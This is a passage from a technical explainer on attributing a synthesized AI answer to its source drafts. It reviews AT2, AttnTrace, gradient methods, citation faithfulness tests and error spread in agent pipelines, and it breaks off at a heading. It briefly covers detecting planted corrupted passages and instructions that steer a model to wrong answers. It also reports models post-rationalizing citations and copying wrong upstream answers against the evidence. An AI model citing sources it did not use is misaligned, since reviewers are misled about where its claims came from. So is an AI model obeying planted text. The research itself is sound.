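Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, answer that question by learning how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives a draft the score

score(draft) = θ₁ × attention₁(draft) + θ₂ × attention₂(draft) + …,

with one term and one coefficient θ for each head. Learning the coefficients takes ablations, but only once for each model:

1. Collect examples, each with an input and a response that the model wrote. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000.
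2. For each example, hide a random half of the input text, on average, and measure the probability of a sentence from the response. Repeat this 32 times.
3. For each of these ablations, add up the scores of the text that remained.
4. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, converted to logits, across all the examples.
5. For a new answer, read the attention weights and apply the formula, without any ablation.

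In step 2, they hide text by blocking attention to it, which avoids shortening the prompt.

The table uses an invented two-head model to show what the coefficients do. Its first two rows give each head's attention to the clinic drafts while the model writes "rose by a fifth". The rest of each head's attention goes to the instructions and the part of the answer already written.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
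|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Plain average | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Weighted sum, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −0.25 | 0.288 | 0.175 | −0.050 |

The plain average ranks draft C first, although C made the phrase less likely. Head 1 matches the earlier ablation results much better than head 2 does. Across the eight combinations of drafts in that table, the sum of head 1's weights for the drafts present has a correlation of 0.84 with the probability of the phrase, compared with 0.05 for head 2. Combining the heads with coefficients of 1 for head 1 and −0.25 for head 2 raises the correlation to 0.88 and makes C's score negative, consistent with its effect on the phrase. These correlations use plain probabilities for simplicity. AT2 would learn such coefficients only if the two heads behaved like this across its training examples.

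The weighted sum still puts A well above B, although the two had identical effects in the ablations. AT2 can give some heads more weight than others, but if the useful heads attend more to one of two equivalent drafts, that draft will still score higher.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts, with 400 examples from each dataset. They used the two measures from the ContextCite experiments: the drop in log-probability after removing the top sources (here five) and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 beat plain averaging and a gradient method on both measures, and roughly matched ContextCite-style fits that used many ablations for every answer. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from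 the task itself.

Learning AT2's coefficients took about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Tracing each new answer then took less than half the time of one pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs 32 passes per answer, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. It therefore suits a company that wants to trace every answer from one synthesizer, but not a reviewer with a single disputed report. The coefficients are also specific to one model. The important heads were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread over many layers in Llama-3.1-8B, so changing the synthesizer requires learning the coefficients again.

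*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) avoids that training by scoring each attention head on a small set of examples whose source passage is known. The score reflects how strongly the head's attention favours that passage and how concentrated the attention is. The method then uses the highest-scoring heads for attribution. This takes less work, but it selects heads that find relevant text, and these may not be the heads that best predict the effect of an ablation.

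Buchmann and Gurevych tested AT2 independently on six Llama and Qwen models. Learned head weights did better than equal ones in almost every combination of model and task. Attention methods worked better on Llama than on Qwen, and they were weaker when the answer did not appear word for word in the source. This applies to the clinic phrase, since "a fifth" appears in none of the drafts. The tests measured whether the methods found supporting documents, so they are only indirect evidence about influence.

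### Attributing an answer to the model's own reasoning

In another AT2 experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed sentences in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's answers to parts of the model's reasoning and to any passage it had been given. They call this thought attribution. It is the closest published case to tracing drafts, because a reasoning model's answer condenses its reasoning much as a synthesized answer condenses drafts. One dataset, DROP, has questions that require counting or calculating from a passage, and the other has questions about people's opinions on global issues. AT2 again beat plain averaging and gradients, and came close to methods that ran many ablations for each answer.

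This is encouraging for draft tracing, but the same model wrote the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text. Drafts by separate agents compete with and repeat one another much more. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that when a later step repeats an earlier one, attention tends to concentrate on the later copy. If the same happens with drafts, draft B could receive most of the weight for the figure 480 because it comes after A. Shuffling the drafts and averaging the scores would reduce this problem but would require additional passes.

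If a synthesizer reasons before it merges the drafts, its answer tokens may attend mostly to that reasoning. In Buchmann and Gurevych's tests on Qwen models, attention methods identified sources more accurately when the calculation left out the reasoning. But this also ignores any influence a draft had on the answer through the reasoning. The alternative is to attribute the answer to the reasoning and the reasoning to the drafts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a suitable method, which attributes each token the model writes to all earlier tokens, then averages the scores into a table of influence between sentences.

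### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) goes back to weighting all heads equally and makes two other changes to the calculation, both of which address problems that drafts are likely to cause.

AttnTrace reports that attention within a passage concentrated on a few tokens, often full stops, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence. It therefore averages the attention on only the five tokens that receive the most in each passage.

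A head's attention weights add up to 1, so passages that say the same thing have to share them. Suppose that before normalising, a head gives a score of 9 to the key token in a corrupted passage and a total of 1 to everything else. The token then gets 9/10 of the weight. With five copies of the passage, each copy's token gets only 9/46, or about 0.20. AttnTrace reduces this dilution by drawing a random 40% of the passages, scoring them with the others absent, and averaging the scores over 30 draws.

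AttnTrace's average has a small flaw because it divides each passage's total by all 30 draws, not just the draws that included the passage. A passage appears in 12 draws on average, but the number typically varies by two or three, so two equally important passages can get noticeably different scores by luck. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this difference. The method also needs more pieces of text than a few whole drafts provide. With three drafts, 40% rounds down to one, so each draw would contain only one draft and the drafts would never appear together. A tracer should split the drafts into passages first.

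Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions with 50 retrieved passages each. Five of the 50 were false texts designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Every method returned five passages. The table shows the share of these that were false on three datasets, and the time per answer on HotpotQA.

| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
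| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.1 |

AT2 did worse than the plain average it was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons: the corrupted passages shared the attention, and the useful heads differ between tasks. The first would also have hurt the plain average, so the second is more likely to explain the gap. AT2 did beat the average when the planted text was an instruction, with a precision of 0.87 against 0.77 on the questions used to test TracLLM. AttnTrace reached 0.99 on the same questions in 22 seconds, which was slightly more accurate than TracLLM and much faster. Learned coefficients may therefore transfer less well than the original AT2 experiments suggested, and are worth checking against a few ablations on real drafts.

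AttnTrace also worked when two planted instructions produced the wrong answer only in combination. It found 98% of such instructions, the same share as TracLLM, in about a twentieth of the time.

Wang and colleagues could not access the attention weights of commercial models, so they used Llama-3.1-8B to read the text and the finished answer. For answers by GPT-5, this method found 97% of the corrupted passages for the NQ questions. It works because a text written to force a certain answer stands out to almost any model. Llama's attention is much less certain to show which of three ordinary drafts GPT-5 relied on.

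### When attention and choice differ

A synthesizer often has to choose between conflicting drafts, and its attention weights can be a poor indicator of which one it chooses. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and up to 160 candidate answers, exactly one of them correct. With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly across positions, while Phi-4-mini attended much more to later ones. Both models still chose early candidates too often.

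In a medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, three models picked from the first fifth of the list between 46% and 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. This preference for early candidates remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the list in reverse, so the models were not simply favouring small numbers. Using total attention to guess Phi-4-mini's choices would have pointed to the wrong end of the list.

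The experiment involved many more candidates than most systems have drafts, and it compared overall attention with overall choices, so it doesn't rule out that particular heads track the choice. But there is reason to expect a mismatch, because a model has to read a candidate to reject it. In the clinic example, a synthesizer that detects the conflict between 480 and 420 may give draft C a lot of attention and still use the figure from A and B. Head 2 in the table above could be doing this.

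Zhang and colleagues saw a related pattern in reasoning models. While a model wrote its answer, some heads followed the matching reasoning steps in order, but they often also followed a second path through an alternative solution or a check. This attention could mean that the model was using the alternative, comparing it with the first path, or ignoring its conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues found "receiver" heads, which direct unusually high attention from all later text to a few sentences. Such a sentence may matter to the whole answer, so its high score is weak evidence that it influenced one particular claim.

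To test whether attention reflected real dependence, Zhang and colleagues paired questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides with the same question about a hexagon. They copied the model's internal values at the deciding word of the reasoning from one run into the other. This moved the answer by up to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete flip). The technique requires matching texts of equal length, which is manageable for one figure in a draft but not for two freely written drafts.

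### Gradients and hidden states

A gradient measures how much an output probability would change if the numbers representing an input token changed very slightly. Computing it requires a backward pass through the model, which takes more time and memory than reading attention weights. The best-developed method of this kind for tracing answers is MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It has two steps:

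1. For every token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities with and without the documents. Keep the tokens whose probabilities change most.
2. For each of those tokens, find the word that the model would have preferred without the documents. Use gradients to find the input tokens that did most to favour the actual word over that alternative, and cite the documents that contain them.

In the clinic example, step 1 would probably pick out "fifth". If the model would have written "tenth" without the drafts, step 2 would be to look for the words that favoured "fifth" over "tenth". This comparison helps separate the source of the figure from text that only made the sentence grammatical.

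On 1,144 test examples in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time without tuning, and 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model that used machine translations reached 84.2%. But the labels measured whether documents supported the answers, rather than whether they influenced them. In one example, the answer said that entering a code can prevent false alarms, but the document explained only how to stop an alarm that had already gone off. MIRAGE cited no document, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document did not support the answer. However, the model could have misread the document, in which case the document did influence the answer and would be relevant to tracing.

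In the AttnTrace experiments, a simple gradient method did badly on long inputs, with a precision of between 0.05 and 0.33. Newer versions may do better. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, judged by the effect of removing tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) works backward from the chosen output word through the layers, and was tested against attention and gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B. It was the only method that remained faithful in both of the paper's very different settings. Neither comparison involved merging drafts. More elaborate gradient methods are not always worth the extra computation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared three gradient methods on reasoning steps, and the one that needed the most computation brought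 only a small improvement.

Other methods compare *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model holds for each token. They link a word in the answer to the input words with the most similar hidden states. Qi and colleagues object that similarity doesn't capture how the model used the text. Drafts A and B could have nearly identical hidden states for "480" even if the synthesizer had relied on only one of them.

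All these methods require access to the model's internals. If a service reveals only token probabilities, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. Its method uses only forward passes to estimate how much each reasoning step contributed to later text, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores predicted the effects of changing the reasoning better than the scores from the other methods tested.

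## Checking the citations a model gives for its own answer

A tracer can also have the synthesizer cite the drafts as it writes. This needs no extra runs and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates its citations the same way as the rest of the text, so it can cite a draft that doesn't support the claim or that it didn't use.

### Getting a synthesizer to cite

The usual method is to label the drafts and tell the synthesizer to cite a label after each sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a strict version with numbered passages from a search component. The model had to answer from the passages alone, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. Small models don't always follow such rules, and the basic 7-billion-parameter model in the study broke the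 format in 35 of 350 answers on one dataset and 123 of 414 on another.

Allowing only one citation per sentence makes it clear which words each citation covers, but it works poorly for drafts. In the clinic example, drafts A and B both give the figure 480, and the synthesizer could cite only one of them. A prompt for merging drafts should allow several labels per sentence and include a label for claims that came from no draft.

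Some services have built-in citations, including Anthropic's, which divides the supplied documents into chunks and uses software to convert the model's citations into quoted text and its location. Anthropic guarantees that these citations are valid pointers to the documents. A developer who supplied each draft as a document could be sure that every quoted passage appears in the drafts, but not that the passage supports the claim or that the model used it.

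The alternative is to write the answer first and attach citations in a separate step. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and citation correctness. For tracing, citations added afterwards show only which drafts support which claims. They may identify the draft that shaped a claim, but only because its text matches the claim.

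### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited text supports the statement and *faithful* if the text also had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document says that Berlin is the capital, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the first document may have taken the answer from it. It may also have generated the answer without using the document, then cited the document because it matched. They call the second process *post-rationalization*. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened. Post-rationalization can also produce an incorrect citation, such as when the model cites the nightlife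 document because it contains the word "Berlin".

Under this definition, a faithful citation must also be correct, which is awkward for draft tracing. Suppose the synthesizer relied on draft C, misread the 5% rise as a rise of one fifth, and cited C. The citation isn't correct, because C contradicts the claim, but it would lead a reviewer to the passage the synthesizer misread. It is more useful to treat faithfulness and correctness as independent and call a citation faithful whenever it points to a text the model used.

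### Citations on claims from memory

*Cited but Unused* estimated how often models cite passages for claims they made from memory. It took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the model the question again. If the model repeated the original number, the paper counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims counted as coming from memory, about as often as they did to claims taken from the passages.

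The rates depend on how believable the edit is. A 7-billion-parameter model kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when the new date was two to five years from the original, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may use a passage normally but reject an absurd date in it, so the higher rates probably overstate how often the original answers came from memory.

A standard entailment model could not tell the two kinds of claim apart. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to a model answering from memory picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary passages, but it doesn't fit this test, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the number in the claim. A competent checker should have caught all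 35, so the result mostly shows that standard entailment models handle numbers badly.

An early version of the experiment changed the numbers in the passages but not in their titles. This roughly doubled the measured rates, because models could still read the original numbers in the titles. A tracer who edits a number in a draft therefore needs to change it in headings and tables too.

### The planting test

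Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move it as long as the answer stays the same. Their test, adapted to drafts, has five steps:

1. Have the synthesizer write an answer with citations.
2. Choose a cited claim and copy a few of its words.
3. Append those words to a draft that the answer did not cite for that claim. Change nothing else, and leave the cited draft in place.
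4. Rerun the synthesizer with the same instructions.
5. Find the claim in the new answer and see whether it now cites the altered draft.

Suppose the clinic answer reads "Patient numbers rose by a fifth" and cites draft A. The tracer adds "rose by a fifth" to the end of draft C and reruns the synthesizer. Draft C is a better choice than draft B because B already supports the claim, so the synthesizer could reasonably cite it. If the synthesizer now cites C for the claim, the citation has moved to a draft whose own figures, 400 and 420, contradict it.

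Khan and Bhuyan always copied the four consecutive words with the most characters, which here would be "Patient numbers rose by". These words fit all three drafts and leave out the fifth word, so C would still not state the claim. If the citation moved to C anyway, that would be stronger evidence that the synthesizer was matching words.

Wallat and colleagues tried the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model read five documents for each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then planted a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", in a document. These phrases were typically two to four tokens long. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

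These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. They also note that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, an assumption they did not check.

### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other groups had trained from it. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets and gave every model the same five passages per question. In the main version of the test, they planted words in a passage that the answer had not cited.

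In one case, the basic model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. The table shows how often this happened with the basic model.

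| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they label exploratory. The counts in the table add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, so the pooled figure must use some other weighting. The differences between datasets are more informative. RAGTruth's passages come from the web and its answers are longer, but the study can't show which difference explains its low rate.

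The rate on NQ is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with questions from the same source. They excluded cases in which the statement didn't reappear, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if the citation had stayed the same in all of those cases, their rate would still be 36% to 40%. The rest may come from differences in the model, prompt or choice of planted words.

The main improvement in the replication is a control, a run with the same passages but without the planted words. The effect of planting is

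P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the models ran without randomness, so they would write the original answer again, which did not cite the passage for the claim. The rates in the table are therefore already the effects of planting.

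When a synthesizer chooses words partly at random, the test needs reruns without the planted words as a control. If the synthesizer cites draft C in 6 of 20 reruns with the planted words (30%) and 1 of 20 without them (5%), the estimated effect is 25 percentage points.

The control made the biggest difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Because they had selected only passages that the answer already cited, the rate without the planted words was 100% when they counted any citation of the passage. Planting the words lowered it by 10 to 21 points, to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, those rates would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although three of the four datasets had too few questions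 for a reliable estimate.

In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted words in the new passage. Models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 control runs, so the planted words caused nearly all the citations it received after planting.

### Training for correct answers

The three search agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The training rewarded all three for correct final answers, and R-Search also for steps in its searches, but it didn't reward any of them for citing the passage it had used.

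Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement in the agents' citations. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the basic model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search had higher rates than the basic model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% versus 2.9%).

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. That is half of the basic model's rate on NQ and more than its whole rate on RAGTruth, so the study could have missed smaller but useful improvements. On HAGRID, the 95% confidence interval for ReSearch runs from −4.9 to +2.5 points, so a reduction of about a third is still possible. The agents also couldn't search during the test, although they had been trained to search.

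### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation doesn't prove that the original was unfaithful. The altered passage does contain the planted words, and the prompt included an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could be following that instruction when it cites the altered passage, and they haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have taken the name from the article in the first run. The second run shows only that four matching words were enough to move the citation.

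A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence, because a model could answer from memory and then look carefully for the passage that best supports its answer. The planted words wouldn't move its citation, but the citation would still be post-rationalized.

The test is therefore better at showing how a model chooses its citations than at showing where its answer came from. A study of a model's internals suggests that choosing citations and finding the answer can be separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or end the sentence. Citing depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. If citing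 also depended on how the model had found the answer, one would expect the model's internal state at the answer word to be among the most decisive factors, but it was not.

The study covered one small model with one document at a time and did not map how the model produced its answers. If larger synthesizers use a similar shortcut, it would help little in choosing between drafts. For example, all three clinic drafts mention the clinic and its patients, so matching names would favour none of them.

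Nobody has run the planting test on a synthesizer merging drafts. Drafts of the same answer share much more wording than retrieved passages do, so a few extra words might have less effect. But a synthesizer that cites by matching words would often find several equally good matches and might choose between them almost arbitrarily. The test can show whether a particular synthesizer's citations are sensitive to wording. If they are, each citation needs a separate check for influence.

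### SelfCite

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers can reward good citations directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built such a reward from ablation. They measured two changes in the log-probability of a claim:

- The *probability drop* is log P(claim | all sources) − log P(claim | all sources except the cited ones). It is large if the claim needed the cited sources.
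- The *probability hold* is log P(claim | cited sources only) − log P(claim | all sources). It is high if the cited sources are enough for the claim.

In the sum of the two, the terms with all the sources cancel out, which leaves

reward = log P(claim | cited sources only) − log P(claim | all sources except the cited ones).

The probabilities in the clinic example show what this reward favours. The table again uses 0.001 for probabilities that round to 0.00.

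| Drafts cited for "rose by a fifth" | Probability with only these drafts | Probability without these drafts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.90 | −6.80 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.001 | 6.68 |

Citing A and B together gets the highest reward. Unlike leave-one-out, the reward accounts for the fact that the two drafts can replace each other, provided that one of the candidate citations names both. Citing every draft gets only slightly less reward, so a model could cite too many drafts with little penalty.

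Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, the model wrote its answer, then generated ten possible citations for each claim, and a program kept the one with the highest reward. In the second, they trained the model on 2,000 such answers to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The selected citations tended to be longer, which could have taught the model simply to cite more. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the original citations until the lengths matched. The model scored 64.1 on HotpotQA before training, 71.5 after training with this step, and 60.5 after training without it.

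The experiments started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite individual sentences, and tested it on the five datasets of LongBench-Cite. The score, citation F1, combines how fully the citations support the claims with how many of the cited sentences are relevant.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
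| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's citation service, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 |

The training did not noticeably change the accuracy of the answers. Coming so close to a commercial service with a much larger model is a strong result for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it only concerns whether the citations are correct, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the claims. The reward measures influence, so the citations may also have become more faithful, but this evaluation doesn't test that.

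The reward also shares two weaknesses with the ablation methods it comes from. Like other rescoring methods, it underrates the sources of a claim that repeats an earlier sentence of the answer. When the model has memorized a claim, every possible citation gets a reward near zero, so the model learns little about which citation is right.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest a different training signal, which penalizes the model whenever a citation follows planted words. This doesn't require access to probabilities. But if some moved citations are reasonable responses to the altered text, the penalty could also teach the model to ignore passages that do state the claim.

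### Deciding whether to accept a citation

A reviewer should first check whether the cited draft supports the claim, as in the earlier comparison of the clinic answer with its drafts. If it doesn't, the citation is incorrect, though the claim may still come from a misreading of that draft. If it does, the reviewer should then remove the draft and rerun the synthesizer several times.

In the clinic example, removing draft A alone leaves "rose by a fifth" fairly likely, but removing both A and B makes it very unlikely. The reviewer can then accept that the claim came from both drafts and that citing only A is incomplete.

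If the claim still appears after every supporting draft is removed, the synthesizer can produce it from memory, by its own reasoning or by misreading another draft. It may still have taken the claim from the supporting drafts in the original run. In *Cited but Unused*, a 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but for 191 of those it adopted a false value when the passages contained one. So when the model may already know a fact, changing the figure in every supporting draft is more informative than removing the drafts.

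Checking only the cited drafts can miss others that mattered. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) label every source by whether the answer cites it and whether removing it changes the output. In their worked example, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. By their measure, one of the cited documents had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents had a lot.

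That measure is too crude to show that seven uncited documents shaped the answer. It mostly counts changed words, and a rewritten response can reach the same conclusion in different words. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, which suggests that removing almost any document led to a rewrite. The four labels work better with a count of how often the specific claim reappears. By that count, draft A of the clinic answer would be cited and influential, and draft B would be uncited and influential.

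A citation can pass the checks for correctness and faithfulness even when the claim it supports is false. If the clinic answer cites drafts A and B for "rose by a fifth", the citation passes both checks, but both drafts give the wrong number of patients. The reviewer still has to compare the drafts' figure of 480 with the clinic's records.

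## What happens to a flawed claim when drafts are merged and rewritten

A reviewer can easily check the figure 480 against the clinic's records as long as it appears in the answer. Once a model has calculated with it and reworded the result, the reviewer has less to look up.

### How rewriting hides an error

The table follows 480 through four changes. It assumes that the reviewer has the clinic's records but not the drafts.

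| Change | Resulting text | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | "The clinic treated 480 patients" | Find the correct figure, 420, and replace it |
| Calculation | "Patient numbers rose by 20%" | Recalculate the rise as 5%, without learning which figure was wrong |
| Rewording | "Patient numbers rose by a fifth" | Reject the phrase, but recover only a range for the figure behind it |
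| Loss of a qualification | The same phrase, after draft A had called the count provisional | Reject the phrase, but not discover that there had been a warning |

Calculation loses information because different pairs of numbers can give the same result. A rise of 20% can come from 400 and 480, or from 350 and 420. A reviewer can see from the records that 20% is wrong, but not whether the system had the wrong figure for this year or for last year. If the answer also gives last year's figure as 400, the reviewer can work out that the system used 480 for this year.

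Rewording makes the number vaguer. If "a fifth" can mean anything from 17.5% to 22.5%, the figure it came from lies between 470 and 490. The true rise was 5%, well below that percentage range, so the records still refute the phrase. But another rewrite could produce "demand for the clinic grew strongly", which contains no number. Some people would call 5% strong growth, so the records can't refute that sentence.

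A qualification can disappear at any point. Suppose draft A called 480 "a provisional count that may include repeat visits". That warning is a good reason to check the figure, but the phrase "rose by a fifth" leaves it out. Tracing the phrase back to the right passage in draft A recovers both the figure and the warning, and the check becomes a single lookup again.

### Copying against the evidence

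A model may copy a wrong answer even when it has the evidence to reject it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a chain of two models. The first wrote an answer, and the second received that answer together with evidence, such as text passages or the structure of a database, and wrote the final answer. The study used five benchmarks and five receiving models.

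In 2,667 cases, the receiving model could answer correctly from the evidence alone. Seeing the other model's message changed 297 of those answers (11.1%) to wrong ones. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that 77 matched the specific wrong answer in the message.

Labelling the message "unverified tool output" did not stop the receiver from adopting wrong answers, nor did having it answer the question before seeing the message or instructing it to prioritise the evidence. Pointing out exactly where the message was wrong worked better than a general warning. This suggests tracing could be useful, since a trace can help a reviewer locate the error before sending the text back to a model.

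Removing the messages altogether is not a good solution, because hiding a correct message lowered the receiver's accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points.

### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) is the most detailed study of how errors change along a chain. Its pipeline has four agents, each of which receives only the previous agent's text. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and an editor checks the report for internal consistency.

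Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings that comes with known answers. Right after the researcher's stage, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed amounts of money and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In one illustration, a cost figure for Boeing appears as $71.2 billion when it should be $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. The writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the editor, who has no source documents, approves the reasoning.

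Two detectors examined the text after every stage. GPT-4o acted as a judge without access to the correct figures, and a program compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Editor's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

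In the final text, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%. Detection fell most at the calculation stage, by 11.6 percentage points for the judge and 18.8 for number matching. Turning the results into prose lowered the rates by another 7.2 and 8.1 points, while the editor made little difference.

However, some of the 82 undetected errors may have been harmless because an agent had left them out of its text. The percentages count all 346 errors at every stage, including any that had been left out. In a later experiment with the same errors and a different model, only 60.7% of them were still in the final report when the pipeline had no checks. That figure may be too low, because the test for whether an error was still present seems to look for the planted number itself and could miss an error that survived only as a percentage calculated from that number. The study therefore can't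 show how many of the 82 errors a reader would have seen.

Singh and Pawar also tried other models as judges of the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see. The models detected between 51.4% (Llama-3-70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. All of them detected errors in amounts of money less often than errors in percentages, because a company's reported costs can be 15% too high and still look normal. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen3.5 would detect 60% to 65% of the errors in the final text, but they did not test it there.

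### Checking at every handoff

In the final experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the whole pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one with no checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was a number-matching program. At a handoff, it marked wrong figures and passed a correction to the next agent.

| Measure | No checks | Final check only | Check at every handoff |
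|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checking at every handoff removed most of the errors, with only one false alarm in 266 interventions. But in 87 of those interventions, the wrong figure disappeared and the next agent did not replace it with the right one. Singh and Pawar think these gaps explain the lower consistency score.

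The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The experiment can't establish that, because the final check could detect errors in the report but had no way to get them fixed. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% therefore probably reflects chance variation between runs. A fair comparison would let the final check return the report to the writer with corrections.

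The checks also had the right answers to compare with, which most systems lack. A check against source documents would probably miss more errors. The planted errors were large, and Singh and Pawar expect worse results for errors below 5%. The models were older, and the agents worked one after another in a single chain. Singh and Pawar recommend a check wherever parallel drafts merge, but they are extrapolating from that chain.

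### Why the survival formula fails

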